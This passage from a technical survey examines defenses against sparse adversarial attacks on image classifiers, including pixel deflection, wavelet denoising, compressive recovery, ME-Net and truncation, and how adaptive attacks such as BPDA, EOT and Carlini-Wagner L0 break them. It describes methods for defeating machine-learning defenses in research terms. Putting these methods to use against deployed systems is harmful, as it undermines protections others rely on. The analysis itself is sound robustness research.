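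Zuo and Zeng argue that stronger attack methods don't apply. They say an attacker can't compute the expected transformation that EOT requires, because a CIFAR-10 image has about 7.7 × 10¹⁴⁰ possible masks, and that nobody knows how to apply BPDA to a purifier that is both random and non-differentiable. Neither argument is convincing. EOT estimates an average from a sample of masks, and the size of the sample doesn't depend on how many masks exist. BPDA could then be applied to each sampled mask, since pixels outside the mask pass through unchanged and a weighted average of the neighbors would be a natural smooth substitute for the inpainting. Athalye and colleagues had already combined EOT and BPDA to defeat a similar defense by Guo and colleagues, which drops pixels at random. The detector's second classifier would make the attack more complicated, but Zuo and Zeng did not try this attack.

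Zuo and Zeng also set the attack's confidence margin to zero, reasoning that a higher margin adds a constraint and makes success less likely. Sharma and Chen's results on feature squeezing suggest the opposite, since raising the margin alone was enough to evade that detector. The highest margin Zuo and Zeng tried was 1, in their static tests.

Randomly erasing 10% of the pixels would remove only about 10% of those altered by a sparse attack. An attack that needs all 20 of its altered pixels would still often fail, because all 20 remain in only 12% of draws. But if the attacker alters 25 pixels and any 20 are enough, at least 20 remain in 97% of draws. A one-pixel attack would lose its pixel in about one of the 11 copies on average, and in none of them 31% of the time. A single copy with a different label is weak evidence of an attack, since a clean image also changes its label in 3 to 10%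 of draws.

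## Pixel deflection and wavelet denoising

Pixel deflection relies on chance, like Zuo and Zeng's random erasing, but changes far fewer pixels. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) overwrite about a hundred pixels of an image with randomly chosen neighbors, then smooth the image with a wavelet filter. They reported high accuracy against JSMA, the only sparse attack they tested. But a hundred replacements rarely hit any of the pixels that a sparse attack alters, so something else must restore the correct labels.

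### Swapping pixels away from the object

The basic procedure picks a random pixel p from the whole image and a second random pixel n from the square extending r pixels from p in every direction, then replaces p's value with the original value of n. It repeats this K times. In the main tests, K was 100 and r was 10, so each new value came from a 21×21 square.

The full version tries to spare the object in the picture. Prakash and colleagues reasoned that a classifier depends mostly on the pixels that show the object, while attacks spread their changes over the whole image. Noise in the background should then hurt the attack more than the classifier. To find the object, they use a class activation map, a coarse heat map of where the network sees evidence for a class c:

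M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ · fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ is the output of channel k in the last convolutional layer at position (x, y), and wₖᶜ is the weight of that channel for class c. The network's top class is usually wrong on an attacked image, so its map may point to the wrong place. The purifier therefore combines the maps of the five most likely classes c₁ to c₅, halving the weight each time:

M̂(x, y) = Σᵢ M_cᵢ(x, y) / 2ⁱ

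The correct class usually remains among the five. In 38% of cases, the attack only moved the class that the network had ranked second on the clean image to first place. In ImageNet, the top two classes are often very similar, such as Indian elephant and African elephant.

The purifier divides the map by its maximum, which gives every pixel a value v between 0 and 1. Each time it picks a pixel, it draws a random number from the same range and makes the swap only if that number exceeds v, so it never replaces a pixel at the peak of the map. K is therefore the number of attempts, and the number of swaps is lower. Because classifiers also use the background, Prakash and colleagues didn't blank it out entirely. An airplane, for example, is easier to recognize against the sky.

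The map is poorly suited to sparse attacks. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that attacks ignore the object's location mainly when they can change any number of pixels. An attacker limited to 20 pixels has to choose the most influential ones, and an attacker who knows the defense can choose pixels at the peak of the map, where the purifier doesn't change them.

### Shrinking wavelet coefficients

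A wavelet transform rewrites an image as averages and differences at several scales. With the simplest wavelet, which Prakash and colleagues used, a 2×2 block with values a, b, c and d becomes one sum and three differences:

- s = (a + b + c + d)/2
- h = (a − b + c − d)/2
- u = (a + b − c − d)/2
- g = (a − b − c + d)/2

The transform then repeats this step on the sums, treating them as a smaller image. It loses no information, so the denoising comes entirely from changing the difference coefficients before reversing the transform. In a photograph, most of these coefficients are close to zero and a few, at edges, are large. Noise adds small differences everywhere, so a filter can remove much of it by suppressing small coefficients.

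Hard thresholding sets every coefficient smaller than a threshold T to zero and keeps the rest. Soft thresholding also moves the rest toward zero by T:

Q(z) = sign(z) · max(0, |z| − T)

The method that Prakash and colleagues chose for setting T, BayesShrink, computes a separate threshold for each scale and orientation:

T = σ²/σₓ

σ is the assumed noise level, which they set to 0.04, and σₓ measures how much the image's own coefficients vary at that scale and orientation. If σₓ is 0.1, T is 0.016. If σₓ is 0.02, T is 0.08, so the filter smooths more where the picture has little detail. An older rule, VisuShrink, uses σ√(2 log N) everywhere, where N is the number of pixels. For a 299×299 image that comes to 0.19. After pixel deflection, BayesShrink gave 98.9% accuracy on clean images and 97.0% on JSMA images, compared with 96.1% and 93.0% for VisuShrink. Hard thresholding reduced clean accuracy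 to 39.5%.

This filter suits attacks that change every pixel slightly, but it does little about a few large changes. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel in a flat 2×2 block by 0.9. All three differences become 0.45 in size. With T = 0.08, soft thresholding reduces them to 0.37, and reversing the transform leaves the pixel raised by 0.78 (87% of the original change) and the other three by 0.04. If the attacker raises the pixel by only 0.1, the differences are 0.05, so the filter sets them to zero and spreads the change evenly, at 0.025 per pixel. Repeating the step at coarser scales removes a little more, whereas a median filter would have erased both changes.

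### Results against uninformed attackers

Prakash and colleagues drew 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and used a ResNet-50 that classified 76% of them correctly. They attacked only those 76%, and used 300 other images to choose one group of settings for all attacks. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the correctly classified images. FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

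| Attack | No purifier | One run | Majority of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| JSMA | 25.5 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| JSMA, larger change | 22.1 | 88.9 | 92.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 4.8 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

The defense lowers overall accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1.3 points in a single run. The 2×2 median filter of Xu and colleagues lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4.3 points.

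JSMA had failed on a quarter of the images before any purification, so 91.5% somewhat overstates the purifier's repair rate. If the purifier kept nearly all of that quarter correct, it restored about 89% of the images on which JSMA had succeeded.

Every attack in the table was static. The paper calls them white-box because the attacker sees the classifier's weights, but in the caption of its comparison with other defenses, it calls the same kind of attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

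The JSMA result also lacks a pixel count. Prakash and colleagues give the size of the change as an L2 value of 0.02, apparently the root-mean-square change per color value. A 299×299 image has 268,203 color values, so the squared changes would add up to 0.02² × 268,203, or about 107. No value can change by more than 1, so the attack changed at least 107 values, which could be as few as 36 pixels. The L2 value doesn't give an upper limit, so JSMA might have changed a hundred pixels, or several thousand by smaller amounts.

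The pixel deflection paper excluded the one-pixel attack, arguing that it does not scale to large images. It tested only the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, on the grounds that the L0 version is of limited use beyond small images, though Xu and colleagues had already run the L0 version on ImageNet photographs.

### What a hundred swaps can remove

A 299×299 image has 89,401 pixels, so 100 swaps touch at most about 0.11% of them. If an attacker has altered ten pixels, the chance that all ten escape replacement is

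(1 − 10/89,401)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.989

The purifier thus leaves every altered pixel in place about 99% of the time, and more often if the activation map covers some of them. When an attack alters 107 pixels, only about one run in nine replaces any of them.

Swaps can also add altered pixels. Each one copies a random neighbor, which is about as likely to be altered as the pixel it overwrites. Away from the borders, deflection without the map leaves the expected number of altered pixels unchanged. The copies probably do little harm, since Vargas and Su found that a successful change seldom works in a random position, but deflection doesn't clean the image the way inpainting does.

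Prakash and colleagues also varied the number of swaps, and their results fit this arithmetic. The second column below is calculated without taking the map into account. The accuracies come from single runs in a separate test, where accuracy under JSMA was 25.9% without the purifier.

| Swaps | Pixels replaced | Accuracy on JSMA images | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.011% | 91.7% | 98.4% |
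| 100 | 0.11% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 87.7% | 94.7% |
| 10,000 | 10.6% | 67.7% | 80.3% |

Accuracy on JSMA images barely changes between 10 and 100 swaps and then falls. If the defense worked by removing altered pixels, that accuracy should rise with the number of swaps, at least relative to clean accuracy. With 10 swaps, the system classified 91.7% of these images correctly, even though so few swaps can't have removed the attack from an image of 89,401 pixels.

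### Why the labels come back

One explanation is that these attacked images were barely misclassified. JSMA stops as soon as the network outputs the wrong label, which can leave the image just past a decision boundary. Even a small disturbance might then push it back. A clean image usually lies further from the boundary, so it keeps its label.

Prakash and colleagues ran parts of the defense separately, and the results support this for JSMA. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column matches the ten-run majorities above, so the figures for deflection alone are probably majorities too. L-BFGS is an early attack that searches for a small L2 change.

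| Attack | JPEG alone | Wavelets alone | Deflection alone | Wavelets and deflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA | 91.6 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 85.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| L-BFGS | 71.8 | 67.2 | 90.3 | 91.6 |
| DeepFool | 67.8 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| FGSM | 49.1 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |

JPEG compression changes almost every pixel slightly, the wavelet filter mainly removes fine texture, and deflection replaces a hundred pixels. On JSMA images, each restores most of the labels. A single run of the complete defense reaches 91.5%, no better than JPEG compression, so its advantage on this attack comes from voting over ten runs.

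If deflection works because the attacks are shallow, it should fail against a static attack that continues past the decision boundary. *FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) tests this, although not with sparse attacks. The attacks targeted randomly chosen labels on 100 ImageNet images and an Inception V3 network, with an L2 change of up to 0.05. The paper describes only the pixel swaps, so it probably tested the defense without the wavelet filter.

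| Attack | Correct label after deflection | Attacker's label after deflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 0% |
| L-BFGS, static | 89% | 2% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, static | 11% | 89% |
| PGD, static | 0% | 100% |

The PGD attack continued past its first success until the change reached the L2 limit. Deflection then restored none of the images, even though the attack did not account for the defense. JPEG compression with a random quality setting restored 76% of the same images. The only other purifier that failed so badly, with 1% accuracy, erased a few small boxes and left the rest of the image unchanged. Purifiers that change few pixels seem to undo only shallow attacks.

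For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Qiu and colleagues report 11%, while Prakash and colleagues report 95.4% with deflection alone. The networks differed, and Qiu and colleagues used targeted attacks, which Prakash and colleagues had left out as "easier to defend". The main difference is probably how far each implementation pushed the image into the wrong class, which can vary a lot between attacks with the same name.

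Other results suggest that the type of disturbance matters. DeepFool pushes images toward the nearest decision boundary, so they should be among the easiest to recover, but JPEG compression alone and wavelet denoising alone leave accuracy at only 67.8% and 61.1%. Prakash and colleagues also tried replacing each chosen pixel with the darkest, brightest or average value in its neighborhood instead of a random neighbor. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was 64.4%, 63.8% and 72.3%, compared with 87.5% for the random neighbor. The darkest and brightest values should disturb the image more, yet they restored fewer labels. Some of the difference may come from new errors that these extreme values caused.

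Geometry also gives a reason for doubt. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image with n color values at a distance ε from a flat boundary. If noise moves the image to a random point within a distance δ, where δ is at least ε, then the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

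The chance that random noise moves an image across the boundary never exceeds one half, because noise is as likely to push the image away from the boundary as toward it. With n = 268,203, noise 100 times as large as the distance to the boundary crosses it less than once in a million tries. At 1,000 times the distance, noise crosses it at most 44% of the time. Sutton and colleagues conclude that adding random noise to an attacked image is very unlikely to restore the right label.

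One run of the full defense restored about 89% of the fooled images, and voting across runs raised accuracy on JSMA images from 91.5% to 97.0%, so for most images the classifier must return the right label in more than half of the runs. If the boundary were flat and deflection's swaps were as likely to raise the correct class's score as to lower it, each run would restore fewer than half of the fooled images, and voting would not help. So either the swaps favor the correct class on average, or the boundary curves around the attacked image so that most directions lead out of the wrong class.

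Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, found signs of such curvature. They measured an image's persistence, the largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the image's label. For the network VGG16 and goldfinch pictures from ImageNet, persistence averaged 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for attacked ones. If color values run from 0 to 1, 0.0011 is about the error from rounding to the usual 256 levels. On the straight path from one natural image to its attacked version, persistence dropped abruptly at the boundary. A flat boundary would have given similar values on both sides.

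The same difference helps explain why clean images keep their labels. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that where the decision boundary curves little, a classifier resists random noise in high dimensions even if a small, well-chosen change can fool it. A natural image can therefore tolerate a hundred random pixel swaps even if it is easy to attack.

Bell and colleagues also found that noise can remove the wrong label without restoring the right one. When they added increasing noise to an attacked image of a goldfinch that the network classified as an indigo bunting, "goldfinch" came back only for a short range of noise levels before other classes replaced it. In some other examples, the correct label never became the most common one. Fragility also depends on the network. On MNIST, attacked digits were less persistent than natural ones for large networks, but more persistent for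 the simplest network (1.68 compared with 0.93), because the attack had needed a large change to succeed.

The evidence favors a narrower version of the hypothesis. Many static examples are fragile, and a small disturbance of the right kind often restores the label, but the outcome depends on the disturbance, the network and how far the attacker pushed the example into the wrong class. None of the geometric measurements used a sparse attack. A direct test would run JSMA past its first success, until the wrong class led by a fixed margin, and count how many labels deflection still restored. If deflection restored as many as when JSMA stopped at its first success, the hypothesis would be wrong for JSMA.

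### The attack that includes the defense

Athalye and Carlini broke pixel deflection within months of its publication, using the implementation that Prakash and colleagues had released. They ran projected gradient descent with BPDA, the substitute-gradient technique described earlier, to get past the swaps. With no color value changed by more than 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. (A trained denoiser fell in the same note.)

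They also made the system output a randomly chosen target label for 97% of images, counting an image only if it produced that label in at least nine of ten runs. An image that produced the label half the time would pass this test only about 1% of the time, so lucky runs can't explain the result.

BPDA works well against deflection because the swaps leave at least 99.88% of the pixels unchanged, which makes the identity an almost exact substitute on the backward pass. Unlike the thresholded purifiers in the previous section, deflection doesn't single out altered pixels.

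The attack also stays within the L2 limits of the original tests. It changes no value by more than 4/255, or 0.0157, so the root-mean-square change can't exceed 0.0157, and Prakash and colleagues allowed 0.02 to 0.04. Their defense therefore fails in the white-box setting against smaller changes than it had appeared to withstand.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, attacked the same defense without gradients, by querying it. Their method keeps a probability distribution over small changes to the image, draws 300 samples from it at each step, and shifts it toward the samples that most reduce the correct class's score. At an L∞ limit of 0.015, it succeeded on every image that the defended system had classified correctly. In the same comparison, BPDA reached 97%, and an older query attack, which tries to estimate the gradient, reached only 8.5%. Testing with only the older attack would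 have made pixel deflection look robust. At its default settings, the newer attack can use up to 180,000 queries per image, so a strict query limit might stop it.

Qiu and colleagues also ran BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 3% at an L2 limit of 0.05 and produced the attacker's label on 91% of images. BPDA was slightly weaker than their static PGD attack, although a static attack should never beat a well-run adaptive one. The reason may be that their BPDA attack stopped as soon as it succeeded once on an image, and the next random draw could undo that success. They wrote in 2020 that whether pixel deflection could withstand advanced attacks "is never explored", but Athalye and Carlini had answered that question in 2018. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) described the method as keeping enough background for classification while mitigating attacks.

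### Under a pixel budget

A limited literature search found no adaptive attack on pixel deflection that restricts the number of altered pixels. The attacks by Athalye and Carlini and by Li and colleagues could change every pixel slightly, so their results don't show how many pixels a sparse attacker would need to change.

The purifier would probably add little to the number of pixels an attacker must change. If an attack needs 50 altered pixels to survive and the attacker changes 51, at least 50 remain after 100 swaps in 99.8% of runs. The attacker would also need some extra pixels to offset the swaps elsewhere in the picture and the wavelet filter, which reduced each change by 13% in the example above. If the classifier's score rose in proportion to the change, offsetting that reduction would take about 15% more pixels, or 58 instead of 50. These are estimates, and a real network could be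 more sensitive to the filter.

The experiment would not be difficult to run. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the current standard for pixel budgets is Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS. Sparse-PGD could use BPDA, replacing the pixel swaps with the identity in the backward pass, and Sparse-RS could run unchanged.

Using several attacks matters because their strengths differ between networks. On one ImageNet transformer with a budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images unbroken and Sparse-PGD 30.5%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two ideas by using the gradient to propose new pixels and their values, but keeping a change only if it improves the actual loss.

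Random swaps would make that last step unreliable, the same problem Sparse-RS has with random purifiers. A white-box attacker can avoid this by fixing, say, 20 sets of swaps, comparing the old and new images under all of them, and drawing fresh sets from time to time to avoid overfitting. The finished images should then be tested on new swaps, with an attack counted as successful if, for example, it works in at least nine of ten trials. The useful measure would be how many pixels the attack needs against the same network with and without the purifier.

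## Sparse recovery and truncation with proofs

Pixel deflection rests on an intuition about where attacks change an image. Some other defenses start from a theorem that limits what an attacker can achieve by changing a given number of pixels to any values. But the theorem may bound only the error left in the cleaned image. Like the rank limit of the median filter, such a bound doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

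### Few frequencies, few altered pixels

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) builds on a difference in how natural pictures and sparse attacks are spread across frequencies. A frequency transform, such as the discrete cosine transform used in JPEG, rewrites a picture of n pixels as a sum of n wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength. In natural pictures, a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. A sparse attack alters only a few pixels, but its effect is spread over all the frequencies.

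Let x be the clean image as a list of n values, U the transform matrix and x̂ = Ux the coefficients. The attacker adds e, which has at most t nonzero entries, so the defender receives y = x + e. Let H_k(v) be v with all but its k largest entries (in absolute value) set to zero. The defender wants H_k(x̂), the coefficients of a compressed version of the clean image.

Compressing the attacked image doesn't give this, since one pixel with an extreme value shifts the large coefficients too. The algorithm of Bafna and colleagues, iterative hard thresholding, therefore estimates the picture and the attack together. Both estimates start at zero, and each step updates them from the previous pair:

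- picture: p_new = H_k(U(y − a_old))
- attack: a_new = H_t(y − U⁻¹p_old)

The first line subtracts the suspected attack from the input and keeps the k largest frequency coefficients. The second subtracts the estimated image from the input and treats the t largest remaining values as the attack.

Four pixels all have gray level 0.5, and the attacker turns one of them white. With k = t = 1 and the sum and differences from the wavelet example as the transform, plain compression returns a uniform gray of 0.625. The algorithm's first five estimates of the gray level are 0.625, 0.375, 0.531, 0.469 and 0.508, and the estimates converge to the original 0.5.

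This works because an image made of few frequencies can't be concentrated in few pixels. Let c be n times the largest squared entry of U. Then c is 1 for the Fourier transform, 2 for a cosine transform of the image flattened into one row, and 4 for the usual two-dimensional cosine transform. Any t pixels hold at most a fraction ckt/n of the squared length of an image with k frequencies. If that fraction is well below 1, the algorithm can't misclassify much of the image as an attack.

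### The error bound

If p is the algorithm's final estimate, Bafna and colleagues prove that after enough steps

‖p − H_k(x̂)‖ ≤ C · √(kt/n) · ‖x̂ − H_k(x̂)‖

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the recovered and the true compressed image. On the right, C is a constant and the last factor is the length of the vector of discarded coefficients, which measures how far the clean image is from having only k frequencies. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the attacker's changes, so the attacker gains nothing by setting a pixel to an extreme value.

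The theorem also needs kt to be at most a small fraction of n. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, noticed that this condition appears in a supporting lemma but is missing from the theorem's statement, apparently by accident. They also worked out explicit constants, and their version requires 27ckt < n.

That is a severe restriction for small images. Bafna and colleagues kept k = 40 coefficients for MNIST, where n is 784. Even with c = 1, its lowest possible value, a single altered pixel gives 27 × 40 = 1,080, which exceeds n, so the explicit guarantee covers no attack. On a 32×32 image with c = 2, the product kt can be at most 18, and an attacker who changes 20 pixels exceeds that even if the image has only one frequency. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm can work when it isn't met, but no theorem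 guarantees that it will.

### From a close image to a right label

To defend a classifier, Bafna and colleagues train it on compressed images, run the recovery algorithm on each incoming image, and classify the result. The argument that the label will be right needs five premises:

1. In the clean image, k coefficients carry nearly all of the picture.
2. The attacker changes at most t pixels, and the defender knows t.
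3. The product kt is small enough compared with n.
4. The network classifies the compressed clean image correctly.
5. The network gives the same label to every image within the recovery error of that compressed image.

The first three give the error bound. The fourth held up well in tests, where training on compressed images lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. The theorem doesn't help establish the fifth, which is the usual requirement that the network be robust to changes within an L2 limit, so the defense replaces one unsolved problem with another. A network certified against L2 changes of that size would guarantee the fifth, but an ordinarily trained one doesn't.

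The numbers show how large the gap is. Dhaliwal and Hambrook tested their bound on MNIST with k = 4 and up to three altered pixels. The guaranteed error averaged about 10.2, while a typical MNIST digit has a total Euclidean length of only about 9. An error within the guarantee could erase the digit. The measured error was far smaller, 0.19 on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10, but they had altered random pixels by random amounts, which is not the worst case. And 0.27 is already more than the average distance of 0.214 at which He and colleagues' L2 attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network. (The networks differ, and a sparse attacker can't steer the leftover error freely, so this doesn't prove that an attack exists.)

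Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might remain within the recovery error, and that an attacker could try to design an image that the algorithm "corrects" into one of them. They thought it was unclear how to do this because they believed the defense was non-differentiable. As a precaution, they suggested starting the algorithm from random vectors so that the attacker couldn't predict the exact result. They didn't use random starts in their experiments, and the precaution relies on adversarial examples being rare within the recovery error, which they didn't test. An attacker could also average over the random starts with expectation over transformation (EOT).

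### Static tests

The experiments used only static attacks. This table gives accuracy in percent under JSMA, with randomly chosen targets.

| Pixels changed | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, recovered | Fashion-MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 15 | 70.6 | 93.5 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| 30 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 24.8 | 83.1 |
| 55 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 80.2 |

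JSMA was a weak attack here. Without recovery, the network's accuracy on MNIST levelled off at about 30% once JSMA altered 45 pixels, whereas the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack fooled the same kind of network on every image. Recovery raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from zero to 72.8% on MNIST and 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, but the algorithm was given the exact number of altered pixels for each image, which a real defender wouldn't know.

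Bafna and colleagues also tried a variant against adversarial patches about 80 pixels wide on 224×224 ImageNet pictures. Patches this large are far beyond what the original algorithm can repair, so the variant tries each block of the image as the possible location of the patch and picks the one whose removal leaves the simplest frequency pattern. The patch, again static, cut accuracy on 700 pictures from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the variant raised it to 59.7%.

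### The attack that counts pixels

Before running any experiments for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues doubted the reported accuracy of more than 75% on MNIST with 55 altered pixels. Earlier work had found that altering 25 pixels is enough to change which digit people think they see.

Tramèr and colleagues started from the code that Bafna and colleagues had released, put the recovery algorithm in front of the network, and ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack unchanged on the combination. The attack needed no substitute gradient, because H_k and H_t, like a median filter, only copy or drop values, and standard software can differentiate the whole loop. It ran up to 500 steps of gradient descent each time before deciding which pixels to restore. To save time, they made a single untargeted attempt, although targeting each wrong label in turn would have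 found smaller changes.

The median adaptive attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended network, so the defense did not measurably increase the number of pixels an attacker had to change. Recovery had kept 93.5% accuracy on MNIST against static JSMA at 15 pixels, but the adaptive attack needed no more than 15 on half the images.

Unlike the published breaks of median filtering and pixel deflection, this attack could change only a set number of pixels, the kind of limit Bafna and colleagues had designed their defense for.

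The break is consistent with the theorem. The conclusion about labels is false for this network, so at least one premise must have failed, but the break doesn't show which. At 15 pixels and k = 40, the third premise is far from satisfied, and the fifth never had any support. Measuring the distance between the recovered adversarial images and the compressed clean ones would distinguish these two failures. A large distance would mean that recovery had failed, and a small one that the network couldn't tolerate the remaining difference.

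### More recovery algorithms

Dhaliwal and Hambrook call the general scheme compressive recovery defense. They extend it by adding a second algorithm for sparse attacks, basis pursuit, and by proving bounds for L2 and L∞ attacks. Basis pursuit looks for the picture and attack that explain y and whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

Some of these bounds are too weak to show that recovery improves on the attacked image. One version for sparse attacks allows larger k and t, requiring only 8ckt < n, but its error bound is then at least twice ‖x̂ − H_k(x̂)‖ + ‖e‖. Returning the attacked image unchanged would guarantee an error of at most half that bound. Similarly, the L2 theorem guarantees an error of at most 6η when the attacker's change has L2 norm at most η, but the attacked image is already within η of the original.

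One real attack was tested within the theorem's conditions, the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 images that had first been enlarged to 125×125. With n = 15,625 and one altered value per color channel, the theorem permits k = 275. The attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to zero, and recovery restored it to 71.8%. The enlargement helps only if the attacker alters the larger image. If the attacker alters one pixel of the original 32×32 image and the defender then enlarges it, that pixel becomes about 15 pixels.

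Dhaliwal and Hambrook acknowledge that the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack and JSMA fall well outside the theorem's conditions. On CIFAR-10, these attacks changed an average of 18 and 34 pixels, respectively. Iterative hard thresholding raised accuracy from 8.7% to 83.0% on the first and from 2.7% to 63.2% on the second, compared with 84.9% on clean images. Basis pursuit reached about 67% on both. Dhaliwal and Hambrook explain these results by arguing that the matrix behaves well for most images, even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it for all. That may be right, but an adaptive attacker looks for the exceptions. These attacks were also static, and the paper's only comment on adaptive attacks is that they seem non-trivial to build.

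*Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) continues this line of work with a system that chooses a recovery algorithm at each step based on the pattern of the remaining error. Its tests include the JSMA attack. "Adaptive" in the title describes the defense, not the attacker.

### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (2019) also assumes that images have a simple structure, but describes it with matrices instead of frequencies. It drops each entry of the image with some probability, then fills in the gaps by matrix estimation, which looks for a matrix with few independent patterns that fits the surviving entries. One version discards small singular values, and another minimizes the sum of all singular values. The classifier trains on many reconstructions of each image. Unlike Bafna and colleagues' algorithm, ME-Net has no separate term for the attack, so it treats any altered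 pixel that survives the random dropping as genuine data.

The designers claimed better robustness than earlier defenses under strong white-box and black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found the designers' evaluation fairly thorough, except that the main attack used BPDA with the identity and didn't average over the random masks at each step. Random restarts don't make up for the missing averaging. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 8/255 for the version that discards small singular values.

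| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with EOT, 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

Adversarial training without ME-Net keeps more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made an adversarially trained network worse. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak for the network to learn much about the worst case. The stronger attack also reduced accuracy to 13% for the version of ME-Net that minimizes the sum of singular values.

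They then looked for the source of the remaining 15%. The matrix estimation did almost nothing on CIFAR-10, since its output was roughly the masked image with the gaps still in it. But without any preprocessing, the classifier kept about 10% accuracy under the same limit, which is unusual for a network that never trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged pictures apparently gave it some robustness.

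### Trimming inside the classifier

The recovery argument lacks a premise because its proof covers only the recovered image, not the classifier applied to it. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under L0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, avoid this gap by building the protection into the classifier's computation.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and decides by the sign of the sum. If values can be arbitrarily large, changing just one can flip the sign. The truncated version sorts the products, drops the t largest and the t smallest, and adds up the rest. Like a median filter, it limits the effect of extreme values.

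Suppose the products are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The ordinary sum is 1.2, and the truncated sum with t = 1 is 0.9. If an attacker changes the first product to −100, the ordinary sum falls to −99.3. The truncated sum excludes the smallest product, −100, and the largest, 0.4, so it is 0.3, still positive.

If x′ differs from x in at most t values, and ⟨w, x′⟩ₜ is the truncated sum, Delgosha and colleagues prove that

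|⟨w, x′⟩ₜ − ⟨w, x⟩| ≤ 8t · maxᵢ |wᵢxᵢ|

The right side depends only on the clean input. If the clean sum is further from zero than this bound, no change to t values can flip the decision. This certifies a linear classifier's decision without any assumption about later steps.

### What is proved for Gaussian mixtures

Delgosha and colleagues study an idealized source of data to find out whether any classifier could do better. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of d features follows a normal distribution centered at yμᵢ. In their simplest example, every μᵢ is 1/√d and every variance is 1. Each feature alone carries very little information about the label, but together they allow an error of 15.9% without an attack.

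An attacker can erase this information. When a feature's value is more likely under the true label than under the wrong one, the attacker divides its probability under the wrong label by its probability under the true label. The attacker keeps the value with probability equal to this ratio and otherwise replaces it with a random number. Each feature then has the same distribution under both labels, so the data contain no information about the label and no purifier can recover it. The attack changes about 0.8√d features on average, or 22 of 784.

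Truncation comes close to this limit. As d grows, the truncated classifier's error approaches 15.9%, the error without an attack, if the attacker's budget stays well below √(d/log d). Once the budget exceeds √d·log d, no classifier does better than random guessing. The error therefore rises sharply within a narrow range of budgets around √d, whereas for other choices of the means it rises gradually.

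Truncation sometimes must be combined with filtration, which discards some features. Suppose one feature has a much larger mean, d^(−1/3), than the others. It is the most informative feature and therefore the attacker's best target. A classifier that keeps it can tolerate up to about d^(1/3) changes, while one that ignores it can tolerate up to about d^(1/2). With a million features, these limits are roughly 100 and 1,000 changes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

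These results concern very large d. For 784 features and one altered value, the explicit bound on the error is above 100%, so it is uninformative. With a million features, it guarantees an error of at most 37% against one altered value, but it is no better than guessing once about six values are altered. The proof that truncation is optimal also assumes that the features are independent given the label, which is not true of neighboring pixels. *Binary Classification Under L0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the result beyond Gaussian noise. Its classifier truncates likelihoods instead of products, and again matches the best possible error as d grows.

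### What is only measured on images

In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022), Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues extended truncation to neural networks. They drop the ten largest and ten smallest products from every sum in the first layer, and train the network on adversarial examples generated by Sparse-RS. They prove that truncation with the best weights is asymptotically optimal in the Gaussian model, and for neural networks they use adversarial training in place of a search for those weights. For CIFAR-10, they place truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, and describe this step as heuristic.

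No proof guarantees the predicted label in either case. The bound above still limits how far each first-layer sum can move, to 80 times its largest product when t is 10, but the later layers can amplify this movement. A proof would need the same premise that Bafna and colleagues lacked, applied here to the layers after the first.

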